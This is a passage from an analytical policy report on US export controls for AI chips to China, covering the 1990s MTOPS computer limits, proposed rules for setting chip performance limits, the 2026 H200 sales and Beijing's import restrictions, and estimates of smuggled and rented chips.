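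They used these premises to set a range for the limit. The lower end was the power of the best computer that a hostile country could already get, either from its own industry or because nobody could practically stop it from spreading. The upper end was the power needed for the least demanding important military task that such a computer couldn't do. A limit below the range would be unenforceable, and one above it would allow exports of computers powerful enough for that task.

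Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound for the limit at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997. Military research tasks began to cluster at about 7,000 MTOPS, and operational tasks, such as detailed weather forecasting, at about 10,000. The government set the limit at 7,000 for civilian buyers in the third tier. Goodman and colleagues also recommended reviewing the limit at least once a year, because officials tended to put off changes until industry pressure had built up.

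Their method resembles a limit based on the rival's best chip, but the rival's own industry hardly affected the result because the computers they considered uncontrollable were mostly American. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that Russia, China and India had built powerful computers of their own, apparently with limited capabilities. Two of the three big Japanese makers reported no sales to third-tier countries, and Japan, Germany and Britain had controls similar to the American ones. GAO concluded that third-tier countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions.

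GAO also criticized the study for offering no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. For instance, the researchers asserted that control would cost too much without estimating the cost. They had worked on the study for only about three months.

#### What happened as the limit rose

The number of computer export licenses fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997, and exporters took over much of the work of screening customers, sometimes with bad results. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to illegally exporting 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and paid the maximum fine, $8.5 million. A Sun Microsystems computer was found at a Chinese military research institute and had to be sent back.

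Congress responded by requiring exporters to give notice of sales above 2,000 MTOPS to third-tier countries. It also told the president to justify every increase in the limit with an assessment of foreign supply, military uses and the effect on national security. GAO repeatedly found these justifications inadequate. For example, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the president's August 2000 report covered only 22 of 172 known military applications that ran on computers up to the new limit.

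By then, laboratories had linked ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit of 28,000 on single machines. GAO called the whole system ineffective for this reason. Experts also told the auditors that MTOPS had become a poor measure of speed because it ignored how quickly a computer could fetch data from memory.

The 2002 increase to 190,000 MTOPS shows the risk of raising a limit based on forecasts. Computer companies had told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available early that year, and that foreign rivals would take the sales if the limit didn't rise. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of the ten manufacturers named in the president's report, Unisys, was making such a server. Some of the others planned one for 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make one. Commerce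 had not formally studied foreign availability because, its officials said, industry had made its case informally.

The State Department conceded gaps in the analysis but defended the decision to raise the limit, arguing that clusters had made powerful computers impossible to control. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had found that a cluster did not provide the same capabilities as a single powerful machine. The government raised the limit without settling this disagreement.

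Washington was still right to raise the limit, although it relied on the sellers to tell it when and by how much. New desktop computers in 2004 ranged from 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1996 limit would have covered many ordinary home and office computers. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) had already judged in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* that the controls were viable but much weaker than before.

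### Where AI chips differ

The processors that exceeded the old limits were sold to millions of people, through more dealers than any government could watch. AI chips are also small and numerous, which helps smugglers, but TSMC makes nearly all the leading ones, and most go into large data centers. A government therefore has a much better chance of controlling them than it had of controlling personal computers.

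The old controls were also meant to prevent particular tasks, and the computing power needed for a given task does not rise over time. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS. Once desktop computers could do the same work, export limits could no longer keep anyone from doing it. The computing power needed to compete in AI does rise, because the largest training runs keep growing. A chip that was good enough to compete with in 2022 is a handicap in 2026, and giving a rival more or fewer of them still makes a difference. Some military uses of AI are closer to the F-22 case, since a finished model that guides a drone needs no more computing power next year than it does now.

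Buyers got around the MTOPS limits by clustering ordinary computers, which they could get in any quantity. AI developers in China also link many chips, but they can't get enough of them. The total supply of chips therefore matters more than it did in the 1990s, and the speed of a single chip matters less.

Lost sales are a bigger concern today than in 2004. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that license applications to export computer equipment, technology and software to China totaled $35 million in fiscal 2004. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion from the H20 restriction alone.

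### Four rules for moving a limit

A government that wants a standing rule instead of debating the limit every year has four main choices. It can keep the limit at a fixed number, set it a fixed distance behind the best American chip, match it to the rival's best chip, or cap the total computing power the rival obtains.

The table shows what the first three would have meant for TPP. The second row starts from the January 2026 limit and doubles it every 1.43 years, the rate at which Del Sozzo and colleagues found 16-bit speed was doubling. The last two rows use Huawei's latest schedule for the Ascend 950, 960 and 970 and the speeds it announced for them in 2025.

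| Rule | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 21,000 | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Fixed lag behind the best American chip | 21,000 | 34,000 | 55,000 |
| Match Huawei's best chip | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| Allow 10 percent more than Huawei's best chip | 8,800 | 17,600 | 35,200 |

The January 2026 limit is more than two and a half times the level that would match Huawei's current Ascend 950, and about 30 percent above the level that would match the 960, planned for 2027. Neither chip can therefore justify the limit. If Huawei delivers the 970 in 2028 as planned, a rule that set the limit to match Huawei's chips would become looser than the January limit.

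#### A fixed number

A fixed limit is the simplest rule to apply, and officials need no information about Huawei to apply it. Chip designers can still build products just under the limit, as Nvidia did with the H20. The gap between the best permitted chip and the best American chip widens every year.

A fixed limit eventually falls below the performance of the rival's own chips. This has already happened to the limits of October 2023, which in practice capped a single-die data center chip at a TPP just under 2,400, less than a third of the Ascend 950's. Selling China such a chip would not give it faster arithmetic per chip than it already has, but would add to its total computing power.

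#### A fixed lag

Lutnick's remark about selling China the fourth-best chip implied a limit set relative to the best American chip, as did Trump's talk of a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30 to 50 percent. Officials again need no data from China to set the limit. The permitted chip stays at a roughly constant fraction of the best American chip's performance, so it keeps improving even if Huawei's chips don't. On the assumptions in the table, the B300 would fit under the TPP limit by 2028.

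American companies could raise this limit by increasing their best chip's official score. If the limit were set at half the B300's TPP, for example, the chip's fast 4-bit arithmetic would raise the limit from 18,000 to 27,000. A company could also make its older products legal to export by launching an extremely fast chip in small numbers.

#### Matching the rival's best chip

Representative Moolenaar has promoted this rule more than anyone else. In an August 2025 letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), he proposed allowing exports only of chips marginally better than the best China could make at a "commercially relevant scale". BIS would use a yearly intelligence assessment to set limits on TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth.

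In April 2026 Moolenaar introduced a bill called the SCALE Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar proposes semiconductor controls for exports to China*, it would permit exports of chips with up to 110 percent of the performance of those a rival already makes in meaningful quantities, which could mean enough to meet at least a quarter of the rival's annual demand.

A limit based on the 910C would be 50 percent higher than one based on the 950, but it is doubtful that China could make the 910C at scale without foreign parts. The 950 might not qualify either, because it may not meet a quarter of Chinese demand. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei will make 950s worth about 540,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. That would be enough only if total demand were about 2.2 million H100-equivalents or less, and nobody has a reliable figure for total demand.

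A small gap between a chip's announced and actual performance could also decide whether large sales are allowed. The H200's TPP is 15,832, just under the 16,000 that Huawei has announced for the 960. If the finished 960 were 2 percent slower than announced, a strict matching rule would keep the H200 out of China. Officials would have to test the 960 themselves, and testing it wouldn't show how many Huawei could make.

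If the limit also rose to match the rival's memory, it could allow a powerful export. The 960DT is supposed to have 9,600 GB/s of memory bandwidth, twice the H200's. Nvidia could then legally offer a chip with faster memory than its own B300 and about as much arithmetic as an H200, which is an excellent combination for running models. A density limit set at the 950's level would partly restrain this. The 950's density is about 10 and the H200's is about 19, so Nvidia would need nearly twice as much silicon for the same TPP.

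McGuire objects mainly that the rule rewards exaggeration. An American company that wants to sell a better chip to China gains by persuading officials that Huawei's chips are excellent and plentiful. Computer makers had a similar incentive in 2001, and their forecasts helped raise the MTOPS limit too soon. Huawei's interest is less clear, because boasting about its chips could impress customers but might also lead American officials to let Nvidia back into China.

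Huawei's claimed gains may already have influenced the H200 decision. Nellis reported for Reuters in December 2025 that Moolenaar had cited press accounts saying Trump decided partly because of them. Moolenaar objected that the gains came from a chip Huawei had obtained illegally through shell companies, and that its next chip would probably be a step backward. That next chip, the 950, was a step backward in TPP.

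If Nvidia and Huawei keep to their plans, a limit that matched Huawei's chips would leave Nvidia's B300 nearly seven times as powerful as the permitted chip in 2026, and Nvidia's best chip of 2027 about nine times as powerful. But the gap would depend on Huawei's progress, which Washington can influence only indirectly, through its controls on chipmaking equipment and memory.

#### A cap on total computing power

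Moolenaar's August letter also proposed capping China's total computing power at 10 percent of America's, counting both Chinese production and American sales to China. Under the SCALE Act, BIS would by default deny exports that raised the AI hardware under a rival's control above 5 percent of the American total. The 50 percent cap in the January 2026 rule is much narrower, since it applies to each product separately and doesn't count Chinese production.

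Suppose the United States had 20 million H100-equivalents and China had 1.5 million. A cap at 10 percent of the US total would leave room for 500,000 H200s. A 5 percent cap would leave none, because China would already be over it. If Huawei then made another 200,000 H100-equivalents, the room under the 10 percent cap would shrink to 300,000.

Huawei's progress reduces American sales under a cap but increases them under a matching rule. If both rules applied, a company that exaggerated Huawei's output to get a higher performance limit would also lower its own sales quota. Moolenaar's proposal combines the two, which has the advantage of removing part of the incentive to exaggerate.

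A cap leaves designers little to gain by adjusting a chip's specifications, but they could still exploit the way officials count. A cap also requires better information than any of the other rules. Officials would have to estimate China's whole stock of chips, including smuggled ones, and decide whether to count rented ones. Moolenaar's letter relied on a Commerce Department estimate of Huawei's 2025 output that was probably far too low. BIS would also have to divide the quota between Nvidia, AMD and any other sellers. If the cap were a percentage of American computing capacity, China could buy more chips every time American companies built more data centers.

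### The best case for a moving limit

Defenders of a matching rule can fairly argue that export controls should restrict what China lacks. A limit tied to China's own ability stays strict while Chinese chips are poor and loosens only as they improve and the limit becomes less useful. A limit tied to American progress lets China obtain better chips even if its own have not improved. Moolenaar warned in the August letter that using American technology as the bar would let Chinese AI develop "at a far greater speed".

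He also argued that the rule would keep Chinese customers dependent on American hardware, and that companies could plan around a published method more easily than around sudden political decisions. The SCALE Act would require the Commerce Department to publish its measurements of Chinese chips and update them regularly, which would let outsiders challenge a forecast like the one of 2001 before the limit rose. In 2026 the rule would also have been stricter than the one BIS adopted, so a moving limit is not always a concession.

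A rule that matches the limit to China's own chips has a weakness, which is that China is short of chips. If Nvidia sold China a million chips as powerful as the Ascend 950, no Chinese buyer would have a better chip than before, but China would gain about 505,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what Huawei will produce in 2026. Those chips would add to Huawei's supply because Huawei already sells everything it can make. Without a cap on the total, a matching rule would therefore let China buy much of the computing power that export controls still keep from it.

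The case for raising the limit will become much stronger if Chinese buyers can get as many domestic chips as they want. Huawei's rotating chairman does not expect that before about 2029. Shorter waiting times and falling prices for Huawei's Ascend chips would be better evidence that supply is meeting demand than any announced specification.

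## Does selling American chips to China hold back Chinese chipmakers?

American sales did little to hold back Chinese chipmakers in 2026, mainly because so few chips arrived. The US government licensed Nvidia to sell H200s to about ten Chinese companies, but Beijing let in only a fraction of the chips, and Huawei went on selling every AI chip it could make. The episode is good evidence of how Beijing responds to an offer of American chips, but much weaker evidence of what would happen to Huawei if Beijing accepted them in bulk.

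### The case for selling

Jensen Huang has argued for years that the controls help Huawei. In remarks prepared for two House committees on December 1, 2026, he said that restricting American suppliers could give Huawei a protected home market in which to expand its scale, technologies and standards, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He compared this to 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became one of the world's largest suppliers. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, has made similar arguments, as have analysts at two Washington think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation.

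Part of the argument is about software. Moving programs from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's CANN takes a lot of engineering, so a company that can buy enough Nvidia chips has little reason to switch. Developers who do switch find bugs, write missing components and train staff, which makes CANN easier for the next developer to adopt. On this view, a ban on sales leads thousands of skilled developers, whom Huawei could not have hired, to test and improve CANN.

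The rest of the argument is about money. In CSIS's version, what a Chinese company spends on H200s can pay for research at Nvidia instead of Huawei. In May 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion and called it "effectively closed to US industry".

Huang (2026) does not argue for unlimited sales. He told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. Nvidia would profit from the policy he recommends, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

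### The case against

Nvidia takes a sale from Huawei only if Huawei could have supplied the chips itself. Suppose Chinese companies want 2.5 million H100-equivalents in a year at current prices, and Chinese chipmakers can supply 1.1 million, roughly what Epoch AI's estimates imply for 2026, leaving a shortfall of 1.4 million. If Nvidia sells China 600,000 H200s, the shortfall drops to 800,000 and Chinese chipmakers still sell everything they make. Imports would start to replace domestic chips only after filling the whole shortfall. The demand figure is an assumption, but Huawei does sell everything it makes.

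This reasoning holds for the number of chips Huawei sells, but it leaves out prices. A shortage lets a seller charge more, so imports that shrink the shortage without ending it could still reduce Huawei's revenue. The reasoning also leaves out software. A developer who gets H200s for training may put off learning to train on Ascends, even if Huawei has other buyers for its chips.

Critics also expect Beijing to protect its own chipmakers whatever Washington allows. If Chinese officials admit American chips only where domestic ones fall short, the imports help Chinese AI developers without hurting Huawei. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in July 2026, "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." He fears the chips would speed up Chinese AI. He also has a commercial interest, because Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who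 would use them.

The H200 would fill some of the biggest gaps in China's chip supply. When Trump approved the sales, McGuire judged it far better for training than any other chip available in China. Each H200 also has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so 600,000 of them would contain more than three and a half times as much as Epoch AI expects Huawei to get from Chinese suppliers in 2026.

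The two sides therefore make different predictions:

| Subject | Case for selling | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese purchases | Companies buy American chips in bulk once Washington allows it | Beijing restricts imports to protect domestic makers |
| Huawei's business | Huawei loses orders or cuts prices when American chips arrive | Huawei sells out either way |
| Software | Developers stay with CUDA if they can buy Nvidia chips, and leave it if they can't | Government pressure moves them to Chinese software in any case |
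| American research | Chipmakers can afford less research without Chinese revenue | Demand elsewhere pays for it |

### From license to delivery

The H200 seemed a good test of these predictions because it was the most powerful data center chip the United States had ever licensed for China, and Chinese internet companies wanted it. By May 2026 the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Each could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips, for a maximum of about a million in total.

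Nvidia had shipped hardly any H200s to China by the summer. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14 that "very few" shipments had taken place and called the quantity "trivial", as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. According to Nvidia's accounts, H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue, or less than $1 billion, in the quarter that ended on July 26. The company said in a filing that Chinese restrictions had left it unable to sell all the H200s covered by its licenses. It took a $400 million charge on the H200 in the first half of its financial year.

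That month Chinese officials were telling Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy a limited number of chips for training models, according to The Information. The officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first approved deliveries were arriving, but that most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside mainland China. An H200 now needed licenses from both the American and Chinese governments.

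By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The next table compares these quantities with Huawei's estimated production, counting each H200 as one H100-equivalent.

| Quantity | H100-equivalents | Compared with Huawei's 2026 output |
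|---|---|---|
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 68 percent |
| Reported ceiling on Beijing's approvals | Under 200,000 | Under 23 percent |
| Deliveries of 10,000 chips to each of five companies (illustration) | 50,000 | 6 percent |
| Huawei's estimated output in 2026 | 880,000 | 100 percent |

The stock of chips that Beijing was keeping out thus had about two-thirds of the computing power that China's leading chipmaker would produce all year. It also had nearly four times the combined computing power of the new Ascend 950DT training chips that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026.

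Nvidia's revenue from China seems too small for a stock of 600,000 chips. On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation data center products, which include the H200, in the quarter that ended on October 25. If an H200 sells for about $25,000, that would be 96,000 chips. Adding the earlier quarter's sales brings the total to perhaps 135,000, which fits the reported deliveries to internet companies much better than it fits the stock. Nvidia or its partners may still have owned most of the chips in Hong Kong, or the two sources may have overstated the size of the stock.

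Reuters reported that Kress said Nvidia was "no longer shipping" these products to China and had no current plans to ship more. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's import limits could explain it, and so could the scandal that had forced Huang out the week before. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter included no licensed Hopper sales to China, but that alone would have been weak evidence of a halt, because the company had also left Chinese data center chips out of its August forecast and then sold $2.4 billion of them.

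Nvidia stopped its licensed sales to China and had not announced a resumption by early December. Two weeks after the halt, Huang was back in his job and still defending those sales.

### Why Beijing kept the chips out

Chinese officials have not published their reasons. The ministries responsible for industry and planning did not answer Reuters' questions about the chips in Hong Kong. Outsiders rely mostly on anonymous sources and the pattern of approvals.

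The goal of self-sufficiency best explains that pattern. According to The Information, officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for running models and were willing to allow H200s for training. Chinese chips are weakest at training, while running finished models is easier to move to Huawei's chips. Beijing was therefore letting in American chips where it most needed them and reserving the rest of the market for domestic suppliers. If it keeps to this policy, American chips can't take much business from Huawei, because officials will block the chips that would.

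The requirement to keep most chips outside the mainland also fits this reading. A Chinese company could use them in a data center elsewhere without making China's domestic industry more dependent on Nvidia. But American rules make that difficult, because BIS still presumes that it will deny licenses for H200s going to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Hong Kong is outside the mainland but counts as part of China under American export rules, so it may be one of the few places where both governments would allow the chips.

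Security worries could produce a similar policy. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any. A chip that runs a popular model handles users' questions and documents, so an official afraid of spying might want domestic chips for that work. The US government's condition that each shipment of H200s pass through an American laboratory is unlikely to have reassured Chinese officials. But officials who believed that the H200 had a back door would probably not let the country's leading AI companies train their best models on it.

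Beijing may also have held back approvals to seek better terms from Washington, such as access to Blackwell chips or chipmaking machines. Trump was due to meet Xi in November, which would have suited such a plan. No public evidence shows that Beijing asked for anything in return for admitting the H200s, so this is the most speculative of the explanations. Beijing could also want self-sufficiency in the long run and still grant temporary access to its market in exchange for concessions.

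Nvidia had already seen something similar with the H20. Washington reopened sales of that chip in July 2025, but Nvidia reported about $50 million in H20 revenue for the quarter ending in October, out of $57 billion overall, and said large orders had "never materialized" (*NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). The H20 was much weaker than the H200, and Huawei could already offer chips with more processing power than the H20. Beijing has been more willing to accept H200s, which suggests that it adjusts its import policy to what domestic chipmakers can do.

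### Huawei's revenue and market share

Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, based on existing orders for the Ascend 950PR, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in an interview in May that Huawei had had a record year and was "flourishing in our absence", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*.

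Huawei's growth doesn't show how much it gained from Nvidia's absence. Memory supply limits Huawei's output, so Huawei could probably have sold the same chips even if Nvidia had been selling freely. Based on Epoch AI's production estimates, Huawei's expected revenue per chip falls from about $9,400 to $8,000, probably because the 950PR is cheaper than the 910C.

Huawei's later price increases are better evidence for Huang's side, since a company selling into a shortage benefits when a stronger rival stays away. The price of the 950PR rose by about 20,000 yuan during 2026. If Huawei charged that much more on all 750,000 units, it would gain 15 billion yuan (roughly $2 billion), about a sixth of its expected AI chip revenue. Large H200 imports might have prevented part of the increase, but Huawei would have lost less than $2 billion, because it sold some chips before the increase and the global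 memory shortage raised its costs.

Huang's claim in the same interview that China had all the chips it needed is harder to defend. It may well be true for national security uses, which he was partly talking about, but market prices showed that it was false for commercial AI. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. More expensive memory probably explains some of the increase, but buyers with plenty of domestic alternatives would not have paid three times as much for a chip that came out in 2024.

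Two forecasts of market share in China differ widely but don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different periods and possibly different sets of chips. Analysts at Bernstein estimate that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market could fall from 66 percent in 2024 to about 8 percent in the coming years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The research firm TrendForce projected that domestic suppliers would take about half of the high-end market in 2026, and that this market would grow by more than 60 percent.

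Actual sales have varied too much for a single figure to mean much. The same article put Nvidia's share at zero, but within months the company had $2.4 billion of licensed sales in China in one quarter. That was 80 percent of the $3 billion average quarter implied by Huawei's forecast, even though Beijing was admitting few chips. Nvidia then stopped shipping. A fall in Nvidia's share is also weak evidence of whether Huawei is catching up, since Huawei could have the whole market and still make too few chips to meet demand.

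Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics card, which is less powerful than the H200 and complies with the export limits, may provide a bigger test. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of them. At list price, the orders were worth over $35 billion, nearly three times Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for the year. Each card costs about $11,700, roughly as much as Huawei's main product, the 950PR. If Beijing allows the cards in, they will compete with the 950PR far more directly than the H200 did, and in much larger numbers. A drop in the 950PR's price or a shorter waiting list would support Huang's argument. If Huawei still sells out without cutting prices, the shortage is too large for even 3 million cards to displace its chips.

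### Software and research

The evidence supports the software argument better than the revenue argument. Leading Chinese laboratories still did most of their training on Nvidia chips in September 2026, although Nvidia had sold very few data center chips in China for a year and a half. They had a large stock of older Nvidia chips and had put years of work into CUDA. The RTX orders suggest that many developers still prefer Nvidia's software when they can get it. This supports Huang's view that CUDA is valuable, but also shows that Chinese developers don't abandon it as soon as sales stop.

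Chinese companies are moving away from CUDA for running models, and Beijing is encouraging the shift. Every company that moves its chatbot to Huawei's Ascend chips gives Huawei's engineers more experience with real workloads. Larger American sales could slow this shift only if Chinese officials let companies use the chips to run models. For training, a few hundred thousand H200s might keep Chinese laboratories on CUDA for another generation of models, just as Huawei is trying to persuade them to train on the 950DT in 2027. That is probably the most Washington could expect from the sales, but they would also give those laboratories better training chips.

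The claim that Chinese sales pay for American research is weak in Nvidia's case. The company's revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter ending in July 2026, up 106 percent from a year earlier. Its operating expenses, which include research, were $8.2 billion, and its operating income was $64 billion. All of the $50 billion a year that Huang once saw in China would have added 13 percent to revenue at that quarter's rate. Nvidia could have doubled its research spending without that money.

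Smaller American firms are less able to absorb lost sales. A chip designer or equipment maker that makes a large share of its sales in China might well cut research if it lost them, so the effect on research needs to be assessed separately for each kind of product.

### American controls and Chinese policy

Beijing's support for domestic chipmakers and Huawei's AI chip business both predate the October 2022 export controls. China set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, released in 2015, called for greater self-sufficiency in advanced technology. Huawei announced its first Ascend AI chips in October 2018. The United States put the company on its trade blacklist in May 2019 and cut off its access to TSMC in 2020.

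Export controls did change how Chinese companies behaved. Before the controls, most of them bought Nvidia chips despite years of official encouragement to buy Chinese ones, because Nvidia's were better and easy to get. Bernstein estimates that Nvidia still had 66 percent of the market in 2024, when it could sell only reduced versions of its chips. Neither Chinese policy alone nor the first two years of American limits had pushed it out. Nvidia's sales collapsed after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025 and Beijing discouraged purchases once the restriction ended. Bernstein attributes Nvidia's expected decline to both American restrictions and Chinese pressure to meet up to 80 percent of demand with domestic chips.

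The order of events makes it hard to tell how far American restrictions, rather than Beijing's own policy, closed the Chinese market. Sudden restrictions gave Chinese companies a reason to find a second supplier and strengthened the case of officials who already favored domestic chips. Beijing might have closed the market eventually anyway, once Huawei had adequate chips to sell. But lifting an American restriction does not restore the earlier market, as the H20 and H200 both showed.

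The controls on chipmaking machines and memory, by contrast, limit how many chips Huawei can make. Beijing can give Huawei customers by blocking Nvidia, and it can replace lost revenue with subsidies, but it can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. As long as Huawei is short of parts rather than customers, those controls affect its output more than any decision about what Nvidia can sell.

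If supply catches up with Chinese demand, American chips will begin to compete with domestic ones for the same buyers, and large sales could take significant business from Huawei. But Beijing would also need American chips least at that point and have the most reason to refuse them.

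## How much restricted computing power does China get anyway?

Smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of the AI computing power that Chinese companies use, according to Grunewald (2026) in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* The estimate is rough because smugglers hide their sales and cloud companies rarely name their customers.

Restricted chips reach Chinese users in three main ways. Smugglers bring them into China without a license, foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy them for use outside China, and Chinese companies rent time on chips abroad that others own. BIS has required licenses for sales to these subsidiaries since 2023. Renting was generally legal until November 2026.

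### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate: AI computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated in two ways how much restricted computing power reaches China. On the export side, it collected public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then subtracted for false or exaggerated reports and added for undiscovered cases, which gave a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, anywhere from about 200 to 12,000, and got 700,000.

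The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that becomes public. Epoch AI assumes about 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion, but allows for 10 to 80 percent. In a simplified version of the calculation, China received all the chips in the smaller cases, three-quarters of those in the largest case (Super Micro) and half of those in the second largest (Megaspeed), which comes to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. If 80 percent of the reports are accurate, the true total is about 610,000 if 25 percent of smuggling becomes public, but only about 300,000 if half does.

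Two earlier estimates are lower, though well within the same range:

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed part of its dealer model from CNAS. Epoch AI reached a higher total mainly because it assumed that smugglers moved newer and more powerful chips.

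#### SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have ended up in China. The figure in Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* is based on one kilowatt per chip, which is too low once servers and cooling are included. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts for an H100 and 2 kilowatts for a B300, 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.1 million H100s or 750,000 B300s. That is between 1.1 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's estimated output for all of 2026. It is also well above Epoch AI's median estimate, but SemiAnalysis's figure covers most of an additional year.

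SemiAnalysis's published evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Part of the gap has legitimate causes. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so only China counts a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia as trade between the two. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which China can buy without restriction.

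Nanos and colleagues use prices to tell the two kinds apart. Servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, more than those Taiwan sends to the United States. Nanos and colleagues estimate the value of this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would be around 220,000 chips.

The price evidence is fairly strong. Expensive memory raised server prices everywhere in 2026, so it can't explain why these servers cost more than American ones. Licensed H200s can't explain it either, because they have to come through the United States. But even if all 220,000 chips were B300s, they would use only about 0.44 gigawatts. Most of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate therefore depends on earlier years and on SemiAnalysis's private data, including its belief that the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States.

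Other researchers have looked for traces of restricted chips in AI models. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that they found traces of Blackwell chips, which the US government is not known to have licensed for China. Such traces can show which chip a developer used, but not whether the chip was in Shanghai or in a rented Malaysian data center.

### Subsidiaries and rented chips

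Purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries are the hardest to measure, and none of these estimates counts them separately. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) sets a presumption of denial for license applications for such purchases, but until the May 2026 guidance, some exporters doubted that the license requirement still applied.

Grunewald's estimate allows a rough guess at rented capacity. By the end of 2025, China had bought legally or made itself about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. If smuggled and rented chips together are almost half of the total, they also come to nearly 1.2 million. Subtracting 660,000 for smuggling leaves up to 540,000 for rented chips. This calculation mixes figures from different dates, and any error in the smuggling estimate carries over to the rental one, so the result shows only the rough scale.

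A company that rents to Chinese customers can be hard to tell apart from a Chinese subsidiary. Megaspeed, a cloud company registered in Singapore, put Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. When New York Times reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and learned that most of the directors were based in China. If Megaspeed was really headquartered in China or had a Chinese ultimate parent, it needed licenses to buy the chips. If not, renting them to Chinese firms was generally legal.

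### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025. According to Grunewald, Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but it has not published a count. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

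If all 50,000 of these chips turned out to be where they should be, the national estimate from the simplified calculation above would fall from about 610,000 H100-equivalents to 430,000.

In a larger allegation, two people who know Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, told The Information that she had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would be more than half of Epoch AI's estimate of all chips smuggled by the end of 2025. Some of these chips may be the ones Megaspeed bought.

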